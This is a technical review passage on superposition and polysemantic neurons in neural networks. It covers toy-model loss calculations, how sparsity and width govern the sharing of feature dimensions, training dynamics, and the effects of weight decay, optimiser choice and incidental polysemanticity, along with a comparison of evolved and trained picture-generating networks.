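Scherlis and colleagues found a model simple enough to solve. The correct output is Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. The network has m neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network's output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. Unlike the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which returns the features themselves, this network has to compute a function of them.

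When a neuron responds to two features, squaring their sum produces the two squares the network needs and also an unwanted product, xᵢxⱼ. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how far the network is from giving each square its correct weight, and the second is the loss from the unwanted products.

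The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. It is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. A coin flip between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible, and a normal distribution has 3. Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are uniformly distributed on an interval centered at zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). A high k makes the first sum matter more relative to the second, because the unwanted products are large only when two features are active together.

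After choosing the best length for every direction, the marginal return of feature i is

2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)]²

The capacity Cᵢ appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. If k is above 3, the return falls as capacity grows, and features can share dimensions. If k is below 3, the return rises, and the m most important features get a dimension each while the network drops the rest. If k is exactly 3, the return is constant. The sparse features just described have k above 3 whenever p is below 0.6, so even fairly common features can share dimensions in this model.

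An example with three features, two dimensions and a kurtosis of 9 shows how the allocation works. A kurtosis of 9 corresponds to features that are active on a fifth of inputs. The first sliver of a dimension then returns 16 times as much as the last. Two of the features have importance 1, and the third has importance V. As long as all three have partial shares, the capacity of the third is

3V/(2 + V) − 1/3

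This reaches 0 at V = 0.25 and 1 at V = 1.6.

| Importance of the third feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 or more | 1 | 0.50 |

When the third feature's importance is below 0.25, representing it isn't worth the interference it would cause, and the other two features each keep a dimension. Above 1.6, the third feature has its own dimension and the other two share the remaining one. Between these values, its share grows smoothly as theirs shrinks.

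Making the features rarer widens the range of importance over which they share dimensions, mostly at the lower end. If they are active on 2% of inputs, the kurtosis is 90, and the third feature shares when its importance is between about 0.02 and 1.96. The upper limit never passes 2, however rare the features are. So sparsity lets the layer represent a minor feature, but a sufficiently important one still gets its own dimension.

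### How far the result carries over

The threshold of 3 applies to this loss and to independent features with mean zero, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as a general rule for sparse features. The general pattern seems more robust than the exact threshold. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of their own design and of the Elhage design, with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed relative of ReLU) activations. The networks of their own design switched abruptly from dropping a feature to giving it a whole dimension when features were dense, but had a region of sharing in between when features were sparse. The details varied, and in the Elhage design with six features and three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

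The two designs also divide the space differently. The Elhage model tends to arrange features in opposite pairs, with each pair in its own dimension, while the quadratic model puts all the features with partial shares in one large group. This is probably because the squared length of each arrow within a group has to be proportional to its capacity. The best lengths in the quadratic model follow this rule anyway, so one large group works well. The Elhage model has to return each feature at its original strength, so it works better with many small groups whose lengths can be set independently.

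The way features are grouped can make one layer harder to interpret than another with the same width and number of features. When the groups are small, one can choose axes that each mix only a few features, which is impossible when all the features form one large group.

### More features first, then cleaner ones

The marginal-returns argument assumes a fixed width. Guo and colleagues varied the width in the experiments with n = 10,000 identical features, of which an average of E = 50 were active. Only layers wider than a critical width of order E log(n/E) represented every feature.

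In the narrow layers, the lengths of the feature directions fell into two clusters, one near zero and one of order 1. As the width grew, more features moved into the second cluster, until the first was empty. The fraction of features represented rose continuously to 1, so Guo and colleagues call the change a continuous phase transition. Their trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above, while the simplest version of their theory gives a threshold of 265.

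The theory's formulas suggest why a network would treat identical features differently. A feature with a tiny share of a dimension is lost in interference, and the negative bias that suppresses the interference also suppresses the feature, so the first small amount of capacity brings almost no benefit. The benefit of adding more capacity then rises steeply before it diminishes. When width is limited, it is therefore best to give some features a share large enough to be useful and the others none. For this data, that share is about 0.027 of a dimension, and 10,000 such shares need a width of 265.

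The loss follows a different law on each side. Well below the critical width, dropped features account for most of it, and the average squared error per feature is close to

(E/n)(v² + s²)

where v and s² are the mean and variance of an active feature's value. This is about 0.0067 here. It doesn't depend on the width, and it doubles if twice as many features are active. Well above the critical width, interference accounts for the loss, which is approximately

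(2s²E²/(mn)) log(n/E)

For this data, the loss is about 0.88/m, or 0.0009 at a width of 1,000 and half that at 2,000. If twice as many features are active, the loss nearly quadruples, because twice as many readings must be accurate and each has twice as many sources of interference.

The critical width is also twice the width at which a feature's own loss is the same whether the network stores or drops it. Adding a feature to a crowded layer increases the interference in reading every other feature, so storing the last features lowers the total loss only when the network is wide enough to offset this added interference.

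The layers are in superposition on both sides of the transition. In the trained networks, the number of represented features per dimension was highest near the transition, at about 29 for a width of 350, compared with 10 for a width of 1,000. So while a layer is too narrow to represent every feature, widening it makes the network more capable by adding features it had been dropping, but doesn't reduce the overlap between features. Extra width reduces the overlap only after the layer represents every feature.

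In a variant where all directions had the same length, Guo and colleagues found that the average squared overlap matched the theoretical minimum in every setting they tested. The network could still improve on a random arrangement with the same average overlap. At larger widths, it skewed the interference toward negative values, which the ReLU removes.

### When some features are more common than others

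Some real features occur more often than others. When Guo and colleagues varied how often features occurred, keeping the average number active the same, the frequent ones entered the layer first and occupied more of it. The rare ones entered last, which raised the critical width. The loss fell because the most frequent features had the least interference.

This description holds only when feature frequencies differ moderately. If frequency falls off much faster than one over a feature's rank, the two clusters merge even in narrow layers. Features then range gradually from well represented to barely represented, with no clear transition. Word frequencies in natural language fall off at roughly one over rank, which is close to where the description stops working.

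Liu and colleagues found a related division in toy models that represented every feature. A group made up mostly of frequent features had overlaps close to the Welch minimum, and the rarer features overlapped more. At width m, the first group had about m²/2 features, or around 450 at a width of 30. This is close to the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally.

The same experiments show that a training penalty can outweigh the loss's incentive to fit more features into limited width. When the penalty on large weights was strong enough, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the others, even though some of those were useful.

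### Whether scale alone could end the pressure

Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear in large enough networks. The answer depends on how many useful features there are and how quickly importance declines from the most important feature to the least.

A network needs far less width to represent every feature than to give each its own dimension. For 10,000 features with 50 active, a width of a few hundred is enough to represent them all, but separating them takes 10,000. With a million features and still 50 active, the formula for the critical width gives about 500, while separation takes a million. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a similar result for reading features back: when the layer is wide compared with the number of active features, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width per active feature. Doubling the width then roughly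 squares the number that fit. If the number of features keeps rising but the number active at once barely does, a growing network can represent them all without ever coming close to separating them.

If the number of active features grows in proportion to the total, so does the critical width. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, each feature was active with a fixed probability and there were many more features than dimensions. Doubling the width doubled the number of features learned.

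Features could also stop sharing dimensions before each has its own, if the leftover features weren't worth including. In the quadratic model, a network with m dimensions gives one to each of the m most important features and drops the rest only if feature m is at least (k − 1)/2 times as important as feature m + 1, where k is the kurtosis. With a kurtosis of 9, importance would have to fall by at least a factor of four exactly where the dimensions run out. With features active on 1% of inputs, it would have to fall there by a factor of about 90 or more.

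If importance declines smoothly, there is no such cliff. Suppose it falls as one over rank, so that the hundredth feature is a hundredth as important as the first, and the kurtosis is again 9. Adding up the capacities in the formula of Scherlis and colleagues shows that a wide layer of width m gives about 0.54m features their own dimensions and fits another 1.62m into the remaining dimensions. A network ten times as wide would have ten times as many features of each kind. The features in superposition would be less important than before, so the most important part of the network would become easier to read, but the fraction of represented features that share dimensions would stay at three quarters.

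Scale alone can end the pressure only if the number of useful features is limited and width catches up with it. A narrow task with a fixed list of properties could meet this condition, but language seems less likely to. Even if tokens were the only features, there would be more than ten times as many as a few thousand dimensions can separate. Liu and colleagues also observe that models between about 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers rather than widening them.

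The importance curve of real features determines how width is divided, but the toy models assume this curve instead of measuring it. Elhage and colleagues suggest estimating it by training models of different sizes and comparing their losses. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that measuring a network's loss might show how many features natural language contains, because the data determine where the transition falls and how large the loss is.

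## Whether gradient descent finds the shared arrangement

The calculations so far rank arrangements of weights by their loss, but gradient descent can stop at an arrangement that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Shi and colleagues draw this distinction for the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues. The diagrams from trained networks show where training ended, and the exact calculations compare only a few candidate arrangements. To reduce noise, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each point in the diagram and discarded the one with the highest loss. Step 3 of the argument holds only if training reaches superposition without much help from this kind of selection.

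### How a feature's direction grows and turns

Suppose that all features are equally important, that exactly one is active at a time with value 1, and that there is no bias. The toy model's loss is then, up to a constant factor,

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Differentiating with respect to one arrow shows that gradient descent moves wᵢ in proportion to

(1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)wⱼ

where the sum covers only those other features whose arrows have a positive dot product with wᵢ.

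The first term stretches a short arrow along its own direction until its length is one. It is proportional to the arrow's length while the arrow is short, so growth starts slowly and then speeds up. The second term pushes wᵢ away from every arrow that points partly the same way. Arrows more than 90 degrees away exert no push because the ReLU removes their interference, so two features can settle in opposite directions. In a linear network, the sum would include every other feature, and a negative dot product would pull the two arrows back toward a right angle.

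When two features share one dimension, the result of training depends on where they start. Let u and v be the positions of the two arrowheads on a line. If they start on opposite sides of zero, neither affects the other. Both arrows grow to length one, and the loss falls from about 2 to 0. If they start on the same side, u changes in proportion to u(1 − u² − v²) and v in proportion to v(1 − u² − v²). Their ratio therefore stays constant, and both stop when u² + v² = 1. The loss there is 1, the same as storing one feature and dropping the other. Half of all random starts put both arrows on the same side, so half of training runs would miss the opposite pair.

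A trainable bias can let gradient descent escape, because the best bias for a dropped feature is positive. With a positive bias, the ReLU no longer clips small negative leaks, so a leak from the first feature could usefully cancel part of the bias. The gradient then pushes v below zero, where the second feature can grow in the opposite direction. Extra dimensions also help, because an arrow in a plane can swing around another instead of having to pass through zero. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with two dimensions were much harder to train than networks with three.

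### Sudden drops in the loss

Training in the toy model often proceeds in steps. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacity of every feature during a run that ended with the features in opposite pairs. Some features jumped between capacities and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these.

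In another run, they gave a network three dimensions and six features, in two groups of three, with the features in each group occurring together. The network first learned roughly what a linear network would learn. It then moved the arrows in several distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve, until they formed an octahedron with each feature opposite one from the other group. Other runs took different routes.

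In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) explained the steps for six features in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. In a pentagon, for example, five features have arrows and the network drops the sixth. Training stayed near one critical point for a while, with the loss almost flat, and then moved quickly to another with lower loss. As the loss fell, a measure of complexity rose. In simple cases, this measure is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights would raise the loss.

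| Arrangement of six features in a plane | Loss | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with a guess of zero for the sixth feature | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with the mean as the guess for the sixth feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Chen and colleagues compared these training runs with Bayesian inference, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. Bayesian inference doesn't follow a path through the weights, so it cannot get stuck. It favours simple arrangements when there are few data points and low-loss ones when there are many. The theory predicted that the favoured arrangement would change from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 data points, and in samples from the distribution it changed between 600 and 700.

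With 1,000 data points, Bayesian inference already favours the hexagon, but gradient descent moved from squares to a pentagon and then corrected the guess for the sixth feature. Chen and colleagues never saw a training run move on to the hexagon, although its loss is 22% lower. They think the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

Small downhill steps don't lead from the corrected pentagon to the hexagon. In the corrected pentagon, the sixth feature has no arrow and its bias is 1/12. As in the one-dimensional case, the positive bias lets the other features push the missing arrow away from themselves, but here the five features are evenly spaced, so their pushes cancel. If the arrow had a small length ℓ anyway, better recovery of the sixth feature would lower the loss by about 0.58ℓ² (ignoring a shared constant factor), while interference would raise it by about 1.14ℓ².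 A short arrow therefore shrinks back to zero. Reaching the hexagon takes a long sixth arrow, a strongly negative bias and a rearrangement of the other five arrows.

Chen and colleagues started these runs near squares, or from Bayesian samples based on few data, to make the jumps easier to see, so the runs don't show how often ordinary training misses the hexagon. But Elhage and colleagues also report that gradient descent has trouble moving between geometries, so they often had to train a network several times and keep the best result. For one kind of small network, they trained a thousand copies for each setting, although the typical result often resembled the best one.

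But gradient descent in these models finds some form of superposition much more reliably than it finds the best arrangement. A network stuck at the pentagon still represents five features in two dimensions, and the wider toy models of Elhage and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues also ended in superposition.

### Weight decay as a control

So far the loss has measured only prediction error, but training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Liu and colleagues used it to control how many features their toy models represented, without changing the data or the width. After the ordinary training step, they changed each feature's arrow by

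−ηγwᵢ if γ is zero or positive

−ηγwᵢ(1/|wᵢ| − 1) if γ is negative

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and γ is the strength of the decay. A positive γ shortens every arrow in proportion to its length. A negative γ moves every arrow toward length one, so it lengthens short arrows and shortens long ones.

A simplified calculation shows why positive decay removes features. Suppose a feature has a dimension to itself, and plain gradient descent lengthens its arrow at the rate g(1 − |w|²)|w|, where g is larger for more frequent or more important features. Decay subtracts γ|w| from this rate. If g is greater than γ, the arrow settles at a squared length of 1 − γ/g. If g is smaller, the arrow shrinks to zero. Rare features have a small g, so decay removes them first, even if there is room for them. Liu and colleagues used a modified version of AdamW, an optimiser that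 rescales the gradient, so their exact threshold is different, but a feature's length still depends on the balance between growth and decay.

Negative decay has the opposite effect. The loss gradient on a short arrow is weak because it is proportional to the arrow's length. Negative decay lengthens the arrow by η|γ|(1 − |w|), which is largest when the arrow is short, so it can move a neglected feature away from zero whether or not representing that feature lowers the loss.

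Liu and colleagues measured the share of features each model represented, counting a feature as represented if its arrow was longer than 1/2. The lengths clustered near zero and one, so the exact cutoff mattered little. The researchers varied γ from −1 to 1 in models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. With strong positive decay, the models represented about one feature per dimension, but with weak or negative decay they represented nearly all the features. A network with 50 dimensions could represent about 50 features or nearly 1,000, depending on γ. Changing γ still controlled the number of represented features when the researchers varied how steeply feature frequency fell with rank.

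This result shows that superposition can be useful even when training doesn't produce it. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower prediction error, as step 2 of the argument predicts. But training with strong weight decay still produced little superposition, because it minimised prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. So the moderate claim that ordinary training yields superposition by default depends on how much regularisation counts as ordinary.

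Large language models don't seem to need negative decay to reach superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons, both untested. Language models minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This loss may favour giving even unimportant tokens a nonzero vector, so that their overlap with other tokens is negative. The models may also be wide enough to fit their whole vocabulary into nearly perpendicular directions. Another of their untested suggestions is that training without weight decay, or with weights held at a fixed length, may work well partly because it encourages superposition.

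### Equal losses with different neurons

Sometimes the loss doesn't favour one arrangement over another. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers. A fixed random projection had compressed them into those numbers, so the features already overlapped in the input. The networks had a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, so each feature could have had at least one neuron to itself.

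Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates reached indistinguishable losses but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that responded mostly to them.

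The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and most of the highly polysemantic ones had positive biases. Here too, the negative biases probably filter out weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron was active and there was no gradient. They then added a slight decay that moved the biases toward zero until the neurons began to respond. They removed the decay for the second half of training, so the finished networks minimised the original loss.

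Almost all the networks trained this way were highly monosemantic, whatever the learning rate. They kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions, which together computed a simple linear correction to the output. Jermyn and colleagues think, with little confidence, that the two kinds of solution lie in separate basins, regions of the weights with no path of equally low loss between them. If so, early training determines which kind a network reaches.

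The number of neurons affected the comparison:

- With 16 to 128 neurons, the starting bias made no visible difference to the loss.
- With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse.
- With more than 512 neurons, they did slightly better.

This fits the idea of capacity pressure, since sharing helped only when there were no more neurons than features. But the differences were small, and even below 512 neurons the negative starting bias made a large fraction of the neurons monosemantic. Monosemantic neurons gradually disappeared as the average number of active features per input approached and passed the 64 input dimensions.

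The method was less reliable on a harder task, computing absolute values. More monosemantic networks had lower loss on this task, but training often produced polysemantic ones unless the learning rate was high or the decay slow. Mixed neurons in a trained network therefore don't prove that mixing lowered its loss.

### What overlaps when data are few

The toy models usually train on an unlimited supply of new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead used a fixed set of T examples and trained on the full set at every step. Their data had 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand, and they scaled every example to the same length. Most of their networks had only two dimensions.

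When the network was trained on few examples, its feature directions looked disordered. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted where each training example landed in the two dimensions, the examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The network had given a direction to each example instead of to each feature. This works because each corner of a regular polygon lies further along its own direction than any other corner does, so a negative bias can zero out the readings for all the other examples. With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions could hold any number of examples this way, as long as no two shared a feature.

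With many examples, the network represented five features as the corners of a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995. With an intermediate number of examples, neither plot showed a clear structure. The error on new data rose in this range before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. The same pattern appeared in networks with more dimensions, where training was also less sensitive to the random starting weights.

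Two researchers replicated the main results, and one of them, Adam Jermyn, tested what determines when networks switch from learning examples to learning features. The switch moved when he changed how often features occurred, but not when he changed the weight decay. Networks began to learn features once each had appeared about ten times in the data, or after about 10,000 examples for features active on one input in a thousand. This rule fitted less well in networks with more dimensions. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and it took the fifth feature's place in the pentagon.

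In experiments by Henighan and colleagues, gradient descent produced overlapping directions with both small and large datasets, but the directions represented individual training examples when the dataset was small and general features when it was large. Someone looking for general features in a network trained on few examples would find no clear structure, even though the network could be described simply in terms of those examples. The researchers leave open whether their account of memorisation applies to real models. If it applies to language models, rare or repeated passages could take up directions that common features would otherwise use.

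### Whether superposition speeds up learning

Superposition could also affect how fast the loss falls. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to copy a simple teacher. The data had 1,024 features, and the feature of rank i occurred with frequency proportional to i⁻ᵃ. The teacher multiplied each feature by i⁻ᵇ, so a larger b made the lower-ranked features matter less.

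Without superposition, the student had 1,024 dimensions and learned each feature separately. The error on a feature shrank exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency, so the student learned common features first. By time t it had learned those up to a rank of about t^(1/a), and the rest accounted for most of the loss. Adding up their contributions gives a loss that falls as t^(−α), where

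α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is only 0.09. Halving the loss then takes about 2,000 times as much training.

With superposition, a projection first compressed the features into between 32 and 512 dimensions. In the middle of training, the loss then fell roughly as 1/t for every combination of a and b that Chen and colleagues tried, so doubling the training time roughly halved it. The projection mixes the features, so each weight affects many of them and the student learns common and rare ones in parallel. Later, the narrow layer limits how low the loss can go.

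The speed-up is largest for the example above. By the formula, α rises to 0.5 when a = 2 and b = 0. When b = 0.5, α equals 1 for any a, so the student without superposition learns at the same rate as the one with it. The speed-up therefore depends on having many rare features that matter as much as common ones.

The comparison also varies more than superposition, because the students in superposition had a ReLU and a trainable bias, while the student without superposition had neither. Chen and colleagues note that the exponent of about 1 appears only with the ReLU and bias, and that their linear calculations don't explain that exponent. A full-width student with a ReLU and bias would be a better control.

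A more basic limit for step 3 is that the projection was random and fixed throughout training, so the student could learn to process the compressed features but could not choose their directions or stop them from overlapping. The experiment therefore shows how a network learns once superposition is in place, but gives no evidence that training would produce it.

### The choice of optimiser

Different optimisers turn the same gradient into different steps, so they could lead to different arrangements. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient of a small batch of examples. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer method, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update about the same size in each of the matrix's directions.

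No published experiment appears to compare how much superposition these three produce in the same model. The studies above can't provide this comparison because they also differ in data, width and regularisation. Chen, Lau and colleagues used SGD, while Liu and colleagues and Henighan and colleagues used versions of AdamW. Superposition appeared with both kinds of optimiser, so it doesn't require Adam's rescaling, though the amount might depend on it.

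Related work gives reasons to expect that optimizers differ in how much superposition they produce. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that SGD tends to settle on the simplest features that fit the training data, while Adam learns a richer set. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks could classify images by a digit or by a telltale pixel. Trained on the same data, networks using SGD relied more on the digit and those using Muon relied more on the pixel. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon's advantage over Adam lies in learning rare associations. Rare features are also the ones that a narrow layer can usually represent only by sharing dimensions. If Muon learns more of them at the same width, it might produce more superposition, but none of these experiments measured overlap between features or counted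 features per dimension.

Optimisers may also affect whether features line up with neurons, which is separate from superposition. In a forum comment, Caples argues that SGD treats all directions in a transformer's residual stream alike, while Adam keeps separate statistics for each coordinate and somehow causes features to align with the coordinates. If so, switching from SGD to Adam could make individual coordinates easier to interpret without reducing the overlap between features. The toy model is small enough to test both effects by training copies from the same initial weights with each optimiser and measuring overlap and alignment separately.

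## Polysemantic neurons in networks with room to spare

Capacity pressure explains mixed neurons by their benefit to the network, but they sometimes form without any benefit. Jermyn and colleagues often found mixed neurons even in networks with two neurons for every feature. To explain such cases, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that one neuron can, by chance, start training more strongly tied to two features than other neurons are, and that pressure toward sparse activations then keeps both features on that neuron permanently.

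### How a head start becomes a shared neuron

Their model is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without a bias, trained on one feature at a time, as in the earlier analysis of how feature directions grow and turn. Here, though, the number of neurons m is at least the number of features n, so every feature could have its own neuron. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which charges a fixed price λ for each unit of activation. Because only one feature is active at a time, the activations are that feature's own arrow, and the penalty adds up to

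λ Σᵢ Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

where wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron.

If we ignore interference and constant factors, the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, at the rate (1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ|, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero.

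The arrow's length changes slowly, so the growth of some weights must nearly balance the shrinkage of others. This puts the threshold at about Σₖ wᵢₖ² / Σₖ |wᵢₖ|, an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 on three neurons, the threshold is about 0.61, so the largest weight grows and the other two shrink. As they shrink, the threshold rises, until a single neuron represents the feature. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic and calculate that it takes time of order 1/λ.

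Each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest. Two features have their largest initial weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features' weight vectors have a positive dot product, and interference shrinks both weights until at least one feature is no longer represented on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so both features stay on the neuron, with final weights of +1 and −1. The loss, including the penalty, is the same as if each feature had its own neuron.

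Half of these collisions have opposite signs, so each pair of features ends up sharing a neuron with probability of about 1/(2m). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives an expected number of polysemantic neurons of about

n²/(4m)

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models across this range of widths and found that the number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to width, with a constant close to the predicted 1/4.

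Adding width therefore reduces the number of shared neurons slowly. With 10,000 features, 10,000 neurons are enough to give each feature its own, but the formula still predicts about 2,500 shared neurons at that width. Doubling the width only halves that number, and reducing it to one takes 25 million neurons.

Such a pair meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions for superposition, because the directions overlap and a single readout recovers both features. But the argument about capability concerns superposition in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, and this layer never does.

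### The role of the data and the penalty

One reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. Encoding two features in opposite directions fails when both are active, so the reader expected polysemantic neurons to become much rarer or perhaps vanish if features were active independently. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features seldom co-occur in practice, but agreed that the effect needed measuring.

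A short calculation suggests that co-occurrence would affect how many pairs form more than whether they last. Suppose two features already share a neuron in opposite directions, and another neuron is unused. Giving one feature a small weight ε on the unused neuron changes the reconstruction error by at most order ε², because ε and −ε have the same effect. The penalty, however, rises in proportion to ε. A small enough weight therefore shrinks back to zero, and the features keep sharing a neuron even though separating them completely would lower the loss.

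The penalty is a bigger limitation because L1 regularisation of activations is not very common, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge. Noise may have a similar effect, and the later version of their work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), adds noise in the neurons as another incidental cause. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* explains how noise can produce sparse activations without a penalty. A ReLU blocks noise when its input is far below zero, so training with noise favours neurons that are firmly off for most inputs and strongly on for the few where they are needed. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also mentions dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout can lead a network to keep redundant copies of its features, which may leave neurons responding to several features.

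Removing the penalty wouldn't be enough to produce monosemantic neurons, because the model would then have no privileged basis and training would leave each feature spread over many neurons.

### When the axes have no special status

A transformer's residual stream is in this position by design, since rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. *ARO* (2026) shows that this holds exactly for transformers with RMSNorm, a common step that rescales activations by their overall size, because rotating before or after the rescaling gives the same result.

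Plain gradient descent also preserves the symmetry. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that if two networks differ only by such a rotation and train on the same data in the same order, they give the same outputs at every step. If the distribution of random starting weights is also unchanged by rotation, every rotated version of the final network is equally likely, and features line up with coordinates only by chance. In a stream with 4,000 coordinates, the largest coordinate of a randomly oriented unit vector is only about 0.06. Each coordinate therefore contains a little of nearly every feature, even if all the features are perpendicular to one another.

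Adam breaks the symmetry because it rescales each coordinate separately. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1) instead of along the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step does point along the gradient, so the two versions of the network start to diverge at the first update.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares matrix recovery with and without a rotation of the hidden coordinates, using the same data and starting point. The rotation changed Adam's final answer by about a third of its size, and gradient descent's by less than one part in 10¹⁵. But neither the original nor the rotated coordinates gave systematically better recovery.

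In larger networks, the effect depends on the architecture. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its parameters. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotation made little difference to ResNet-50, an image classifier.

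These results show that Adam responds to the axes, but not that it puts one feature on each. Its clearest effect on a transformer's activations is to give a few coordinates extremely large values. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) attributes these outliers to optimisers like Adam, and nearly eliminates them by having the optimiser do its rescaling in rotated axes. An outlier coordinate may be no easier to interpret than the others.

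### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also be disorderly in ways other than two features sharing a neuron. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same output but came to produce it in different ways. Each network draws a single picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and its output is the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it can do, and plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel gives a picture of what that neuron does.

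One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones to use as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the networks that generated them. The process had no target image. Kumar and colleagues took the Picbreeder network for a skull and rewrote it as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then kept the architecture, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

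The two networks generate skulls that look identical, but their neurons differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can widen the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorts the whole image. Networks that generate a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and one weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side.

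Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network encodes the same regularity several times, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, and "entangled" means that things that should vary separately, such as the apple's size and its stem, change together. They hypothesize that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations in large models as well as small ones.

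Lack of room cannot explain the difference, because the orderly weights fit in the same architecture. A rotation does not seem to explain it either. When Kumar and colleagues replotted each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, they found only slightly more order. They also varied weights along random directions, which amounts to changing a single weight after a random rotation, and the trained network's skull image still broke up. Networks that used only ReLUs were disorderly too.

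The evidence comes from three small pictures, and the researchers judged by eye how orderly the networks were. They chose which weight changes to display, though they also published the complete set. Picbreeder's users had also spent many generations selecting pictures that people find meaningful, so the networks being compared differ in much more than the optimiser. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone. They cite earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, found larger and apparently less tidy networks than the originals. They suspect that the order of discovery matters, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull.

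For large language models, the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used separate procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 adds both correctly, but it could have either one procedure or several that work.

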